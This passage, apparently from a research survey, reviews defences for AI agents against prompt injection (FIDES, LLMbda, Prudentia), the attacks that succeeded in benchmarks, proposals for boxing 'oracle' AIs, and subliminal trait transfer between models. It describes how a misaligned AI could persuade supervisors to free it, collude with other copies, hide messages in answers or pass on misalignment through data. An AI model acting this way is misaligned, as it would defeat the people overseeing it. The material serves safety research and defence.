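| Slack | o1 | 87.6% | 17.1% | 54.3% |

Hiding untrusted values recovered much of the loss everywhere except in travel. Many travel tasks use tools that the policies allow even in an untrusted context, so the ordinary agent lost little there. GPT-4o often mishandled the hidden values, but the stronger o1 handled them better.

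FIDES lost the most in banking and Slack. In those suites, more than 40% of the tasks require the agent to choose its next step based on what it has read, compared with 5% in office work and 10% in travel. The allowance for small values is meant to help with such tasks, but Costa and colleagues left constrained decoding out of the evaluation because they found it unnecessary for most AgentDojo tasks. In one of their worked examples, the agent asks whether a hotel is rated above 4, reads "true" and books a room. Under the policies used in the evaluation, the booking tool runs only in a trusted context, so reading even that one-bit answer would have blocked the booking.

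The case for letting small untrusted values influence actions therefore rests on the capacity argument. The experiment did not measure how many tasks this would recover, or how often an attacker could do harm with the bits it permits. The Agent Framework release labels everything the quarantined model returns as untrusted, and Microsoft lists constrained decoding as a future step.

One banking task let a small value through by accident. The user asked the agent to change the password if it found a suspicious transaction. FIDES hid the transactions' descriptions but showed their amounts and dates, which the researchers had labelled as trusted. GPT-4o decided that a large payment looked suspicious and changed the password. This broke no policy, but anyone who sends a payment chooses its amount, so a stranger might be able to trigger the password change by sending a large payment.

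Newer models make AgentDojo a weak test of policy checks here too. *Language-Based Agent Control* (Zhou, D'Antoni and Polikarpova, 2026) reports that every model tested resisted all 105 attacks even with the policy checks turned off, both in CaMeL and in the researchers' own system. The researchers caution that attacks are improving and that OpenAI's automated attacker consistently got past GPT-5.5's defences.

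### Asking the user to endorse data

In SA-CUA, software decides whether to endorse an untrusted value, but a system can also let the user decide. Kolluri, Sharma and colleagues (2026) did this in *Optimizing Agent Planning for Security and Autonomy* with Prudentia, an agent built on FIDES. Prudentia tells its privileged model which labels and policies apply, and the model can ask the user to endorse a hidden value before the model opens it. Suppose an email contains a to-do list of ten jobs that each need a consequential action. If the model opens the email without endorsement, the context becomes untrusted and the user has to approve all ten actions, whereas endorsing the email first takes only one approval.

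Kolluri and colleagues argue that earlier comparisons overstated the drawbacks of label checks because benchmarks let the undefended agent act freely, while real assistants without such checks ask for approval before most consequential actions. On AgentDojo with o3-mini, an ordinary agent that had to ask before every consequential action completed 24.3% of tasks without human help. FIDES completed 50.1% and Prudentia 59.1%.

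They also tested Prudentia on WASP, a benchmark of attacks on agents that use simulated GitLab and Reddit sites. No attack succeeded against Prudentia in the 84 test cases, while attacks diverted an ordinary agent in 15% to 61% of cases, depending on the model and the site. The user's tasks only involved posting a comment or upvoting a post, so Prudentia never had to open the untrusted text.

Endorsing an email lets through much more untrusted content than endorsing a boolean. The privileged model reads the whole text as trusted, so an instruction the user overlooked can direct any later action. Ten separate approvals are tedious, but each shows the user one specific action. The experiments could not compare the risks of these two approaches because they had no human participants and assumed a person would stop any harmful action.

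### Explicit secrecy

Costa and colleagues prove a secrecy guarantee called explicit secrecy. It requires that if the tool calls the agent actually made were rerun with different secrets, everything public would come out the same. This means the calls did not copy any secret into public data. Noninterference is stricter because the public results must stay the same even when the agent chooses its calls afresh with the new secrets.

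Suppose an assistant reads secret sales figures, then opens one public web page if sales rose and another if they fell. The owner of both pages can tell from the visit whether sales rose, even though neither address contains a sales figure and each sequence of calls passes the test separately. By the capacity formula, five calls with eight possibilities each could reveal up to 15 bits this way. The assistant could also leak information by taking longer when the figures are bad, and the model does not cover timing.

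Explicit secrecy protects least against a misaligned module that leaks on purpose, because it can encode a secret in its choice of permitted calls. Costa and colleagues trust the language models, so they do not claim to stop this. Their proof also assumes that a model always gives the same answer to the same input, which is not how most assistants run.

### LLMbda's noninterference theorems

Garby and colleagues designed LLMbda, a small programming language for agents, to cover the choice of actions as well. LLMbda labels every value and the conversation with the model. If a secret determines which piece of code runs, LLMbda labels everything that code produces as secret. In the sales example, the address of the chosen page would be secret, and a tool that accepts only public addresses would reject it. LLMbda also stops a program that tries to add to a public conversation inside a branch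 that depends on a secret. Otherwise, whenever the program skipped the branch, the missing addition would reveal the secret.

Language models answer partly at random, so the first theorem compares probabilities. Take an observer who may see only certain labels, and two starting points that differ only in data the observer may not see. If both programs always finish, the observer sees every possible result with exactly the same probability in each case. If they sometimes fail to finish, the two sets of probabilities can differ slightly:

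Δ ≤ (d₁ + d₂) / 2

Here Δ is half the sum of the differences in probability over all visible results, and d₁ and d₂ are the two programs' chances of not finishing. If one fails to finish 2% of the time and the other 4%, Δ is at most 3%. A run stopped by a policy check counts as not finishing, so an observer can learn something from seeing that it stopped. Observers could learn more from repeated runs, which is how a secret can leak through CaMeL's untracked retry loop.

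The theorem applies to every program in the language, including code that a model writes while the agent is running. A computer checked the proofs in Lean, a language for formal mathematics. Another theorem shows that the agents' interpreter matches the mathematical definition if the model draws each response from a fixed probability distribution. The proofs therefore concern the software that runs, but they do not cover timing. Developers still have to label data sources correctly and put checks in the tools.

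LLMbda gives a stronger guarantee than FIDES about a compromised or misaligned privileged model. As long as the model's plan contains no endorsements, the model can't bypass the label checks. It could still misuse actions that the checks allow, such as paying a trusted recipient for no reason.

### What endorsement gives up

LLMbda's endorse command relabels a value as trusted. An agent needs this to base a payment on a bill it has read. Endorsing a value gives up the integrity guarantee for that value and for anything computed from it. A second theorem shows that secrets remain protected to the same extent as before, no matter what untrusted data an attacker supplies or which values the program endorses.

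Garby and colleagues illustrate the command with an assistant that replies to email. A quarantined model sorts each message into one of n fixed categories, and the assistant uses the category as the subject of a standard reply. The email tool requires a trusted subject, so the program endorses the category. An attacker who controls the quarantined model can choose among the n subjects but can't write a new one, so each endorsement moves at most log₂ n bits across the trust boundary.

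Garby and colleagues describe a wrapper that checks the list, because the endorse command does not. The wrapper makes an endorsed copy of the value and compares that copy with the list. If the copy matches an entry, the wrapper returns the copy. Otherwise it returns the original, still labelled untrusted. The wrapper endorses before comparing because comparing the untrusted original would make everything in the following branch untrusted, including the endorsed result.

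The log₂ n limit does not count the rejection of a value that isn't on the list. A program that can test the returned value's label can detect a rejection, so log₂(n + 1) is the safer limit, as with any visible refusal. Garby and colleagues have not yet proved a formal limit for the wrapper.

Endorsement also has no effect inside code that came from untrusted data, which keeps an attacker from using the command directly. This protection fails if an earlier endorsement has already made the attacker's text trusted, so Garby and colleagues describe a version that marks each endorsed value and prevents a second endorsement.

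### Two successful attacks in 1,296 runs

Garby and colleagues tested an agent written in LLMbda on AgentDojo's banking tasks. The agent first tries out its code on an invented bank account, because real error messages may contain untrusted data, which would make any plan based on them untrusted too. Once the code works, the agent writes the final plan, including any endorsements, before it sees the real account.

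With the checks always on, the agent completed 36 of 48 ordinary runs with GPT-5.2, 36 with Qwen3.7-plus and 31 with MiMo-v2.5. CaMeL completed about as many without its policy checks and roughly half as many with them. Without the endorse command, the agent's totals fell from 36 to 30 for Qwen and from 31 to 26 for MiMo.

They ran each of the suite's 144 pairs of task and attack three times with each of the three models, for 1,296 runs in all. Attacks succeeded in two runs, both with GPT-5.2. In each, the user had asked the model to make a payment as a text file instructed, and the attacker had replaced the file's contents with a different payment request. The overall success rate of 0.15% is a poor measure of this danger, because the same attack succeeded in two of its three runs with GPT-5.2.

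The agent had endorsed an account number and an amount from the file. The wrapper would have rejected both because neither came from a short list, and Garby and colleagues acknowledge that the wrapper doesn't suit these tasks. A ten-digit account number alone can carry about 33 bits, so the LLMbda benchmark doesn't test small-value endorsement either.

Garby and colleagues regard this attack as evidence of a general limit of information-flow control. The label correctly marks the file as untrusted, but the user has told the agent to follow the file's instructions. A rule based on labels can either block every payment that depends on the file or allow any payment the file specifies. Telling a real bill from a false one requires checking the file's contents against what the user expects to pay.

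They add that three other systems have similar leftover cases on AgentDojo: CaMeL's diverted payment and quoted hotel reviews, and comparable quotations by FIDES and a system called tacit. This agreement is weaker evidence than it seems, because all four systems ran the same benchmark and quoting an attacker's text is a different problem from paying an attacker. The argument about the payment doesn't depend on the agreement, since it applies to any rule that considers only where data came from.

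Checks against independent evidence, like SA-CUA's, could settle some of these cases, but not a payment to an account that no trusted source lists.

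## Proposals to confine an AI to a few possible answers

FIDES and LLMbda limit what an outsider can do through a compromised module. In an older group of proposals, mostly from the 2010s, the AI itself is the adversary. Many of them concern an oracle, an AI that can affect the world only by answering questions. The answers usually go to a person, and the danger is that they will lead that person to release the AI or do something else that serves its aims.

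*Thinking inside the box* (Armstrong, Sandberg and Bostrom, 2012) examined ways to control an oracle and found that even this narrow design "presents considerable challenges". One challenge is that an oracle might persuade its supervisor to let it out. In informal experiments where one person played the oracle and another the supervisor, the oracle players succeeded surprisingly often, according to *Safe Uses of AI Oracles* (Armstrong and O'Rourke, 2017). These games are weak evidence about AI, but if people can sometimes talk their way out, a more persuasive system probably could too.

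### The low-bandwidth oracle

Armstrong and O'Rourke assume the worst case, in which the oracle is arbitrarily intelligent and gets the highest possible reward if it escapes. They also assume that at least one possible output would lead to its release, so an oracle with unrestricted output will produce it.

The low-bandwidth oracle has to choose from a fixed list of answers that its developers know or strongly suspect to be safe. In the most extreme version, it answers a single question with yes or no. For more general questions, the proposal is to estimate the length of the shortest dangerous message and allow only answers shorter than that.

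The list defines part of the question and the reward defines the rest. Suppose L contains the companies on a stock exchange, and the developers want to know whose shares will do best over the next week. After the week is over, they find the rank r(o) of the company the oracle named, and give it the reward

R(o) = (|L| − r(o)) / (|L| − 1)

where |L| is the number of companies. With 16 companies, naming the best one earns 1, the fourth best earns 0.8 and the worst earns nothing. The method also works for vaguer goals. To find a promising research project, the developers could fund the oracle's choice along with a random one from the list, then reward the oracle according to how much better its choice turned out.

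The reward has to be episodic, meaning that the oracle cares only about the reward for its current answer. Otherwise it might give a series of individually harmless answers that are dangerous together. Assuming that the oracle cares only about the current reward is a strong assumption about a misaligned module, whose aims may extend well beyond one question. If the assumption is false, the list would still limit each answer, but the reward would no longer give the module a reason to answer honestly.

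Babcock, Kramar and Yampolskiy (2017), in *Guidelines for Artificial Intelligence Containment*, start from the theory of "basic AI drives", which predicts that an advanced AI with almost any goal will also try to preserve itself, improve itself and acquire resources. They argue that even if the theory is wrong, it may still serve as an upper bound on how hard containment could be.

They distinguish three levels of containment. Light containment uses ordinary tools such as firewalls and software sandboxes. Medium containment adds modestly burdensome measures, such as preventing the AI from accumulating information about its researchers between runs. Heavy containment is meant to hold a superintelligence. For example, researchers could allow only a few yes/no answers and shuffle them securely before releasing them, presumably so that the AI can't hide a message in their order.

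Babcock and his co-authors expect that heavy containment would make a developer fall behind competitors, so few developers would adopt it. They see containment as a way for researchers to test an AI safely while they work on systems that learn human values or accept correction, not as a long-term solution. A few yes/no answers might be enough for some tests, even if far too few for ordinary work.

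### Bits and harm

Suppose a city asks an AI which of 16 plans it should use to repair its water mains, then carries out whichever plan the AI names. By the capacity formula, the answer carries 4 bits, too few for an argument or a threat. The most harm a hostile AI can do with one answer is the harm done by the worst plan on the list. That might be a few streets without water for a day, but if one of the plans would contaminate the water supply, the AI can poison the city with the same 4 bits. Cutting the list to two plans doesn't help if the dangerous plan is one of them.

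Let H(a) be the harm that follows if the receiver acts on answer a. Then

harm from one answer ≤ the largest H(a) for any a in L

The number of bits does not appear in this limit. A one-bit choice can be more dangerous than a ten-bit choice, depending on what the receiver will do.

The number of bits in an answer limits how much a hostile adviser can increase the risk compared with choosing at random. Suppose the list has n answers and acting on a random one leads to disaster with probability p. Each answer is chosen with probability 1/n, so no single answer can lead to disaster with probability greater than n × p. With 16 plans and a p of one in a million, a hostile adviser can raise the risk to at most 16 in a million. But if one of the 16 plans is certain to cause a disaster, p is at least 1 in 16, and the adviser can raise the risk to 1 by recommending that plan.

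A short answer is therefore reassuring only if an answer picked at random from the same list would already be very safe. Somebody has to examine every entry, and what the receiver would do with it, to establish that. A designer can also reduce the harm at the receiving end, for example by capping payments or choosing plans that the city can reverse.

Armstrong and O'Rourke's safety argument is mostly about one kind of harm, the oracle's release, which a yes or no is very unlikely to cause. A false "yes" about whether a bridge can carry a heavy lorry could still kill the driver, even if the oracle stayed in its box.

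### Answers that influence what they predict

People read the low-bandwidth oracle's answer before they know the outcome, so the answer may help make itself true. If investors buy shares in the company it names, the price may rise. Rubi and Johannes, in *Underspecification of Oracle AI*, suggest that oracles may be easier to align because they work in a more limited domain, but list this kind of influence on the world as a major concern. *Counterfactual Planning in AGI Systems* (2021) adds that an oracle with a lot of freedom in phrasing may well choose wording that makes its prediction come true. An oracle limited to a fixed list can't choose its wording, but it may still influence the outcome through the answer it picks.

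Armstrong and O'Rourke recommend questions whose best answer is the same whether or not the oracle gives it. The worst questions are those where naming an unlikely outcome makes that outcome likely.

Their paper also describes a counterfactual oracle, which can give answers of any length. Occasionally, an "erasure" hides the answer from everyone. An automatic system then waits to see what happens and rewards the oracle for accuracy. Otherwise, the developers shut the oracle down with no reward before reading its answer. The oracle can earn a reward only when nobody reads what it wrote, so it has nothing to gain by manipulating readers. This holds only if the oracle can't manipulate the automatic system and, again, cares only about its reward.

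Armstrong and O'Rourke tested the idea with a small neural network that predicted the profits of 26 invented companies. If the public saw a prediction, the company's profit became the sum of 70% of what it would otherwise have been and 60% of the predicted figure. For example, a company that would have earned 6 earned 7.8 after a prediction of 6. The network's error fell to zero in rounds where its prediction was erased, but not in rounds where the public saw it, because the network had learned to predict what profits would be if nobody saw its predictions.

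An oracle rewarded for accuracy in the public rounds would instead have predicted 10.5 for that company, the only prediction that would have come true once published (0.7 × 6 + 0.6 × 10.5 = 10.5). Its record would have looked perfect, so checking an oracle's past accuracy can't reveal that it is influencing what it predicts.

### Repeated questions and collusion

A series of answers can cause harm even when each answer is restricted. In the water example, closing either of two mains might be harmless, but closing both would cut off a hospital. An adviser that recommends one closure a week could cut off the hospital even though each recommendation looks safe.

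Armstrong and O'Rourke give a similar example with two oracles. Suppose developers trust messages of up to 5 bits, but their question has 1,024 possible answers, so the answer takes 10 bits. They could ask one oracle for the first half of the answer and another for the second. This is safe if they can verify the first half, reward the first oracle and shut it down before asking the second. If they can verify only the complete answer, each oracle can supply half of a dangerous 10-bit message.

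A low-bandwidth oracle is best suited to questions that developers can divide into small parts and verify one at a time. Developers also need to limit the total number of questions, because users can ask for any text one bit at a time. A 1,000-character program would take about 8,000 yes/no questions.

The two oracles could cooperate without communicating. A comment on *Oracle paper*, a forum discussion of these designs, considers answers that make every future oracle more likely to be released. One oracle might get free, take power and release the others. Each oracle might then favour such answers because it expects the others to do the same.

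Drexler replies in *Reframing Superintelligence* (2019) that developers can readily prevent collusion. Collusion is easiest among a few similar systems that make repeated decisions and can observe one another. It is hard among many different systems that have opposing objectives and make one-time decisions in private. Drexler recommends having several systems propose answers and a varied group of critics look for flaws, since any one critic could expose a deception. He also recommends that each system be a fixed copy that keeps no memory between problems, which resembles Lampson's rule for confined programs.

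Drexler also considers a worst case in which superintelligent systems deduce one another's existence without any contact. Drexler argues that such systems would also deduce that some of the others were critics with different knowledge and roles, and would conclude that collusion was too risky.

This is a good argument for diversity, but many current designs aren't diverse. Twin Agent, for example, runs the same model on both sides of its interface, and Drexler lists similarity as one of the conditions that favour collusion. A critic's objection also helps only if the people or software receiving it can tell whether it is correct.

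### Answers that come with a proof

The most secure design uses a program that checks mathematical proofs. *Pivotal acts using an unaligned AGI* describes a version in which people give the AI a precisely stated theorem to prove. The program checks the AI's proof, outputs one bit indicating whether it is correct, and discards the proof, so nobody reads what the AI wrote.

This works whatever the AI's aims are. If the theorem has no proof, the AI can't produce a "yes", so it has 0 bits of influence over the result. If a proof exists, the AI can choose only whether to supply it, which gives it at most one bit of influence. Both limits assume that the checker has no exploitable flaw and that the AI can't signal in another way, such as through timing.

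The same method applies to every yes/no problem in the class NP. For these problems, a program can quickly confirm a "yes" if it receives suitable evidence. One example is whether a university can fit 200 exams into 20 time slots without a clash for any student. A program can easily check a proposed timetable, even though finding one may be very hard.

The university would want the timetable itself, though, not just confirmation that one exists. A choice of one slot for each of 200 exams can carry about 864 bits. The checker guarantees that there are no clashes, but the AI may have had its own reasons for choosing this timetable from all the valid ones. Arbital's *Oracle*, an entry on an explanatory website, describes the same trade-off: it may be possible to build a system that safely reports that a theorem has a proof, but there is no apparent way to use it to save the world. That is a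 demanding standard, and an engineer who wants to know whether software meets its specification would ask for much less.

*Auto-formalization of mathematics with Lean*, a 2026 university lecture, points out that a proof checker certifies that a proof establishes a statement, but not that the statement expresses what people meant. If the AI also translates the question into formal language, it could prove something other than what they asked. Saldivar and Slivinski (2026), in *Theoria*, add that formal proof tools don't work for most problems. Language models acting as judges can assess far more, but they produce opaque scores that nobody can audit.

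No proof checker can decide which repair plan is best for a city, so somebody has to judge the answer. *Scaling Laws For Scalable Oversight* (2025) used Elo ratings to model how well weaker systems can oversee stronger ones. In its numerical examples, oversight succeeded less than 52% of the time against systems rated 400 points above the initial overseer, and less often against even stronger systems. In chess, a player with a 400-point advantage is expected to score about ten points for every one the opponent scores.

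The study did not examine message size. A small message removes the AI's opportunity to persuade the judge, but also removes the reasoning that the judge could have checked for mistakes. SA-CUA's designers excluded yes/no answers for a related reason.

### Lists written by an AI

People can examine 16 repair plans that they wrote themselves, but they may not have thought of the best one. Drexler proposes that AI systems write the options and describe the costs, benefits and risks of each, while people choose among them. A decision-maker under time pressure could scan the options and choose quickly.

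Drexler accepts that an adviser rewarded for results has a reason to manipulate its client. Suppose plan A is worth 10 if the client adopts it, but the client is only 30% likely to do so. Plan B is worth 6, and the adviser can present it so attractively that the client is 90% likely to adopt it. Recommending A produces 3 on average and recommending B 5.4, so the adviser recommends B. If developers instead optimise the advice for its value *given that the client follows it*, A scores 10 and B scores 6. The chance of adoption no longer matters, so the adviser gains nothing by manipulating the client.

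This relies on the adviser having the objective its developers chose. Drexler argues more broadly that AI systems can provide almost any service by performing tasks of limited scope and duration. A translation system, for instance, has no goal beyond translating the current sentence. Trying to preserve itself or acquire resources would only waste effort, and developers can train such behaviour away. In *Reframing Superintelligence LLMs 4 years*, Drexler judged that the 2019 report's model of AI development still fitted reality "quite well" four years later.

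The 2026 Claude tests only partly support this view. Anthropic found no goal beyond the assigned task, as Drexler would predict, but the narrow task did not restrict the means the models used.

If the adviser is misaligned, an AI-written menu is a much wider interface than it looks. The client's choice among 16 options still carries 4 bits, but those bits measure the client's influence rather than the AI's, because the AI wrote the whole menu. At 600 characters per option, or about 100 words, the menu can carry roughly 63,000 bits, which leaves plenty of room for persuasion. The limit of n × p doesn't help either, because the AI also determines how dangerous a random choice from the list would be. For example, it could offer 16 versions of the same harmful plan.

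Drexler acknowledges that removing the incentive to manipulate does not remove bad options. Avoiding those depends on how well the options and their assessments are made. Competition could also favour advisers whose advice is appealing rather than good.

It helps to have one system write the list and another choose from it. When SA-CUA's privileged model lists acceptable software packages in advance, a compromised quarantined model can't add an option. This protection is much weaker if both models are copies of the same misaligned model, because one copy can list a harmful option and the other can select it.

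### Small messages to an overseer

Paul Christiano's *Universality and security amplification* describes using small messages to protect the people who supervise an AI, or models that imitate them, an approach known as low-bandwidth oversight. Christiano assumes that the overseers are honest and willing to correct mistakes, but that certain messages could change that. A clever argument, for example, might convince an overseer to sabotage the group's work. Adding more overseers wouldn't help if they all read the same argument, because it could convince every one of them.

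The proposed remedy is to break each question into smaller ones, and those into smaller ones still, until no overseer reads anything complicated enough to contain an attack. Christiano measures complexity by imagining a process that generates questions at random. If it produces question Q with probability μ(Q), the complexity of Q is

k(Q) = −log μ(Q)

A question that the process rarely produces is therefore more complex than a common one. Splitting a question into parts lowers the complexity if many questions lead to the same part. "When did this happen?" could come from a question about the causes of the Great Depression or one about the consequences of the Spanish flu, so it reveals little about the original question. Christiano calculates that if each question is split into 16 parts, each part has to discard about 5 bits of information about the original question.

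Christiano feels "pretty safe" assuming that 10⁸ questions (about 27 bits) contain no attack on a careful overseer, feels "pretty unsafe" assuming this of 10³⁰ (about 100 bits), and is unsure about the range between them. Two words chosen freely from a vocabulary of 10,000 give 10⁸ combinations, and eight give more than 10³⁰.

The lower figure could be tested directly. One person trying a question every 30 seconds, 40 hours a week, would get through about 200,000 a year, and ten people would get through 2 million. Christiano suspects that a slightly selective search would find attacks 10 to 1,000 times as often as random sampling, so the ten people's year of work would be equivalent to 20 million to 2 billion random questions. But nobody has run this search, and the estimates concern well-briefed people, not language models. The 657-bit capacity of Twin Agent's shorter hints is well above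 the range Christiano considers.

Low-bandwidth oversight would make the overseers worse at some tasks. For example, the group would have to translate a French sentence without any translator reading the whole sentence, so the quality would fall. After enough rounds of simplification, the group might know no French and could only suggest consulting a dictionary. Christiano accepts such losses if the group can still learn to use outside expertise safely. Because the overseers would respond to only a limited set of questions, a very large table of prepared human answers could replace them. It is an open question whether enough look-ups in such a table could add up to arbitrarily sophisticated reasoning.

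A group of overseers can also go wrong when no one attacks it. One overseer might ask what the user wants and get a description of the user's values, and another might then ask which behaviour is best according to that description. Each question is short and seems harmless, but together they lead the system to pursue a description of the user's values that may be mistaken.

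## Traits passed between models through number sequences

Numbers can't carry an injected command, so typed handoffs allow them. But a model trained on numbers that another model wrote can pick up that model's traits, even if the numbers have nothing to do with those traits. Cloud, Le and colleagues named this effect in *Subliminal Learning* (2025), and *Nature* published the journal version in April 2026. This matters for narrow interfaces if developers store messages that passed a schema check and later train a model on them.

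### Owls and misaligned answers

The main experiment used copies of OpenAI's GPT-4.1. Nief, Fu and colleagues (2026), in *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact*, repeated it with other models and describe the procedure:

1. The researchers give one copy, the teacher, a system prompt (standing instructions) to love a particular animal.
2. They ask the teacher to continue lists of random three-digit numbers.
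3. A filter discards every reply that breaks the format or contains anything except numbers and separators.
4. They train a fresh copy, the student, on the remaining replies, without the system prompt about the animal.
5. They ask the student questions such as "What is your favorite animal?"

Student models trained on number sequences from a teacher with a favourite animal or tree named that favourite over 60% of the time, according to Nature Asia's *LLM traits can leak into other models through hidden signals in data* (2026). Control students, trained on numbers from a teacher with no favourite, gave the same answer only 12% of the time, so training on numbers alone doesn't explain the preference.

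*Subliminal Learning is Non-Semantic Distillation* (Hadley and Gultepe, 2026) recounts that Cloud and colleagues also looked for the trait in the numbers. Other models acting as judges could not find it, and putting the numbers in a model's prompt, instead of training on them, did not reveal it either. The prompt test is the closest to a privileged model reading a handoff at run time, and it gives no sign that reading the numbers passes on the trait. Shuffling the numbers within each reply destroyed the signal.

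In another experiment, the researchers trained the teacher to be broadly misaligned. They also removed numbers with negative associations from its replies, but the student still gave harmful answers. Live Science's *'The best solution is to murder him in his sleep'* (2026) takes its title from a student's reply to someone who was fed up with her husband. When asked what it would do as ruler of the world, a student proposed eliminating humanity.

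Such examples don't show how often a student gives harmful answers. Liu, Dong and Fan (2026), in *Subliminal Learning as Trait-Direction Drift*, report that in a later experiment 29.55% of malicious responses transferred when the student had no defence.

### Why the models usually have to match

The effect occurred mainly when the teacher and student were the same model. Cloud and colleagues proved a theorem that helps explain this. If the two start with the same parameters (the internal values that training adjusts), a single, sufficiently small training step on the teacher's outputs moves the student's parameters towards the teacher's, whatever the outputs are about.

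A simple case shows why. Let Δ be the small change in parameters that turned the starting model into the teacher. For a given input, this changes the model's outputs by about JΔ, where the matrix J describes how each output depends on each parameter. The student takes a small step to reduce the squared difference between its outputs and the teacher's. Its parameters move by s = ηJᵀJΔ, where η sets the size of the step. The overlap between the student's movement and the teacher's change is

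Δ · s = η |JΔ|²

This can't be negative, so the input affects how far the student moves towards the teacher but can't make it move away. The guarantee no longer holds for a student built on a different model, because its J is different.

The theorem covers only the first of the many steps in real training. Kitkana and Arora (2026), in *Sustained Gradient Alignment Mediates Subliminal Learning in a Multi-Step Setting*, tested what happens after that step in a small network that recognises handwritten digits. The network had ten outputs for the digits and three extra outputs with no meaning. The teacher learned to recognise digits, while the student learned only to imitate the teacher's three extra outputs on images of random noise. The student then identified 55% of real digits on average, compared with about 10% for guessing.

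In 78% of its steps, the student moved a tiny amount in the direction that improves digit recognition. When Kitkana and Arora removed that part of each step, accuracy fell to 10%, but the student still learned the three extra outputs just as well. These tiny movements, repeated over many steps, were enough to transfer the skill.

*Verbalizing Subliminal Learning Effects Using Text Optimization* (2026) reports that traits can transfer between different models if the training questions cover a broad range of subjects. However, Gisler, He and Qiu (2026), in *You Didn't Have to Say It like That*, point out that the data in the cross-model study still contained associations with the trait after filtering. These associations provide a way to detect the trait, and a field that holds only a number has much less room for them.

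### How well the result has held up

Later experiments found the effect with other kinds of data. Egan, Gilligan-Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Defence against the dark arts of distillation*, replaced the numbers with sequences of words from a single category, such as colours, minerals or names. Lists of names passed on a preference for each of the nine animals tested. The effect therefore doesn't depend on numbers, and a handoff made of fixed choices might also transmit traits. News summaries were less consistent, passing on a preference for whales almost every time but never one for giraffes.

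Gisler and colleagues had GPT-4.1 nano rewrite sentences while preserving their meaning. Students trained on rewrites from a teacher that preferred dolphins chose dolphins 19 percentage points more often than students of a neutral teacher. The increase was still 18 points when the sentences insulted dolphins. The effect was strong for only two of the five animals tested, dolphins and eagles.

Results also vary between models. Hadley and Gultepe's student models based on Llama 3.1 chose the target animal almost every time after training on numbers from a prompted teacher, but Nief and colleagues found no effect with Llama 3.1. In *On Mitigation of Subliminal Learning in Large Language Models*, Yanagisawa, Gho and colleagues (2026) tested five open models and found that training on number sequences raised the average probability of naming the target animal by only 3.0 percentage points.

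Nief and colleagues consider the effect a fragile product of LoRA, a training method that leaves a model's original parameters unchanged and learns a small set of additions to them. In their tests, the effect was strongest when that set was medium-sized, and disappeared when they trained all the parameters. In *Subliminal Learning Is Steering Vector Distillation*, Blank, Bhatia and colleagues (2026) also found no transfer when they trained all the parameters of three models. These findings may not apply to the original GPT-4.1 results, because OpenAI does not disclose how its fine-tuning service trains models.

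Whether a student model shows the trait can also depend on its system prompt. One of Nief's student models was trained with a prompt that called it ChatGPT. It mentioned wolves, its teacher's favourite animal, in 97.9% of answers under that prompt but in only 0.9% under a prompt that called it Qwen. This difference is less reassuring for a module in a larger system, since developers may well use the same system prompt in training and deployment.

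### Competing explanations

Zur and colleagues (2025) proposed that the trait passes through accidental links between particular words and numbers. Making a model more likely to write "owl" might also make it more likely to write "087", and training on "087" would then make "owl" more likely. Schrodi and colleagues found that the effect persists without such linked numbers. They traced most of the signal to a few points in the data where teachers with different preferences would have written different numbers.

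*Channel Location Constrains the Auditability of Subliminal Learning* (2026) finds that links between outputs help carry a preference for a particular digit. The effect was small, and the paper does not claim that these links are the main carrier of preferences in general.

Blank and colleagues explain the effect with a steering vector, a fixed pattern added to a model's internal activity that pushes its behaviour in one direction. They found that the teacher's system prompt acts much like one, and that training installs a similar vector in the student. Removing the vector while the teacher wrote its numbers almost eliminated the transfer, and removing it from the trained student eliminated more than half of the acquired preference. Some system prompts don't act like a steering vector, and their traits did not transfer.

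Hadley and Gultepe tested whether the numbers have a meaningful connection to the trait. For example, a cat-loving model might write more nines because people say that cats have nine lives. Random changes to a model's parameters should weaken such connections. However, when the teacher and student received the same random changes, the effect became 1.9 times as strong in Gemma and 1.3 times as strong in Llama. This suggests that the signal depends on accidental features shared by the two models.

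Hadley and Gultepe also found that students of prompted teachers did not imitate a steering vector. This seems to contradict Blank and colleagues, but the two teams derived their vectors differently. Blank and colleagues measured the effect of the system prompt itself, while Hadley and Gultepe used a vector made from requests for information about each animal. Both accounts could be partly right if accidental features determine which numbers the teacher writes and a steering vector describes what the student learns from them.

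*Instilling Behavior by Not Training on Specific Random Numbers* (Long and Paulo, 2026) describes a preliminary experiment that replaced the teacher model with random numbers from an ordinary program. The researchers estimated how training on each number would affect a model's preference for an animal such as the elephant, then left out the numbers expected to reduce it. The choice of numbers changed the model's stated favourite animal. The numbers that worked best differed between models, and even between training runs that used the same procedure.

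### When stored messages become training data

All of these results depend on training. A privileged model's parameters don't change when it reads a score of 7 and then discards it, so the experiments don't show that a number can pass on a trait at run time.

The risk arises when developers keep the messages and train new models on them. Suppose a shop stores the scores that its quarantined model gives to customer reviews and uses them to train a replacement from the same base model. If the old model was misaligned, the replacement could inherit the misalignment, even though every score fit the schema. The journal version of Cloud's paper includes a more general warning, quoted by Live Science, that data from a model misaligned at any stage of development might affect later versions.

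Whether a model is trained to write a text or only to read it also matters. Egan and Gisler trained the student to reproduce the teacher's replies, but not the prompts that came before them. Training a new quarantined model on old handoffs is similar to their experiments because the model learns to write handoffs, but training a privileged model to choose actions after reading those handoffs is less similar because the handoffs are part of its input.

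Narrow fields also carry less information than number sequences. A reply with ten numbers from 0 to 999 can carry almost 100 bits, so 10,000 replies can carry about a million. By comparison, 10,000 pairs of review scores can carry at most 69,000 bits, and 10,000 yes-or-no answers at most 10,000. This suggests that narrow fields would transmit traits more slowly, but nobody has established how many bits a trait needs. Existing demonstrations usually need tens of thousands of examples, according to *Why Subliminal Learning Needs So Much Data* (2026), though several of the experiments above used about 10,000.

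Accuracy limits the signal too. If a misaligned module gives the same answers an aligned one would have given, the stored data is identical and can't pass on the misalignment. A yes-or-no question with a clear answer leaves little room for a trait to affect the data. A score from 0 to 10 leaves more, because a 7 and an 8 may both be reasonable.

A module compromised by prompt injection is probably a smaller source of risk than a misaligned one. Many of the teachers were ordinary models with an added instruction, and a prompt injection also adds an instruction. But an injection in one email would normally affect only the messages the model produces while reading that email, whereas a misaligned module could affect every message in the store.

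### Safeguards

Researchers have tested several defences, mostly with animal preferences and none with handoffs from a working system:

| Safeguard | Evidence so far |
|---|---|
| Filter the data by format and content | Traits still passed through in most experiments |
| Train a student built on a different base model | Usually prevented transfer |
| Keep the student close to its original behaviour early in training | Yanagisawa and colleagues cut the average rise from number sequences from 3.0 to 0.2 points |
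| Limit the student's movement in the direction of a known trait | Liu and colleagues cut the transfer of malicious responses from 29.55% to 6.45% |
| Find and remove an unknown trait from the trained parameters | Egan and colleagues suppressed animal preferences with little effect on task performance |
| Record where data came from and test the model that wrote it | Gisler and colleagues propose this but have not tested it |

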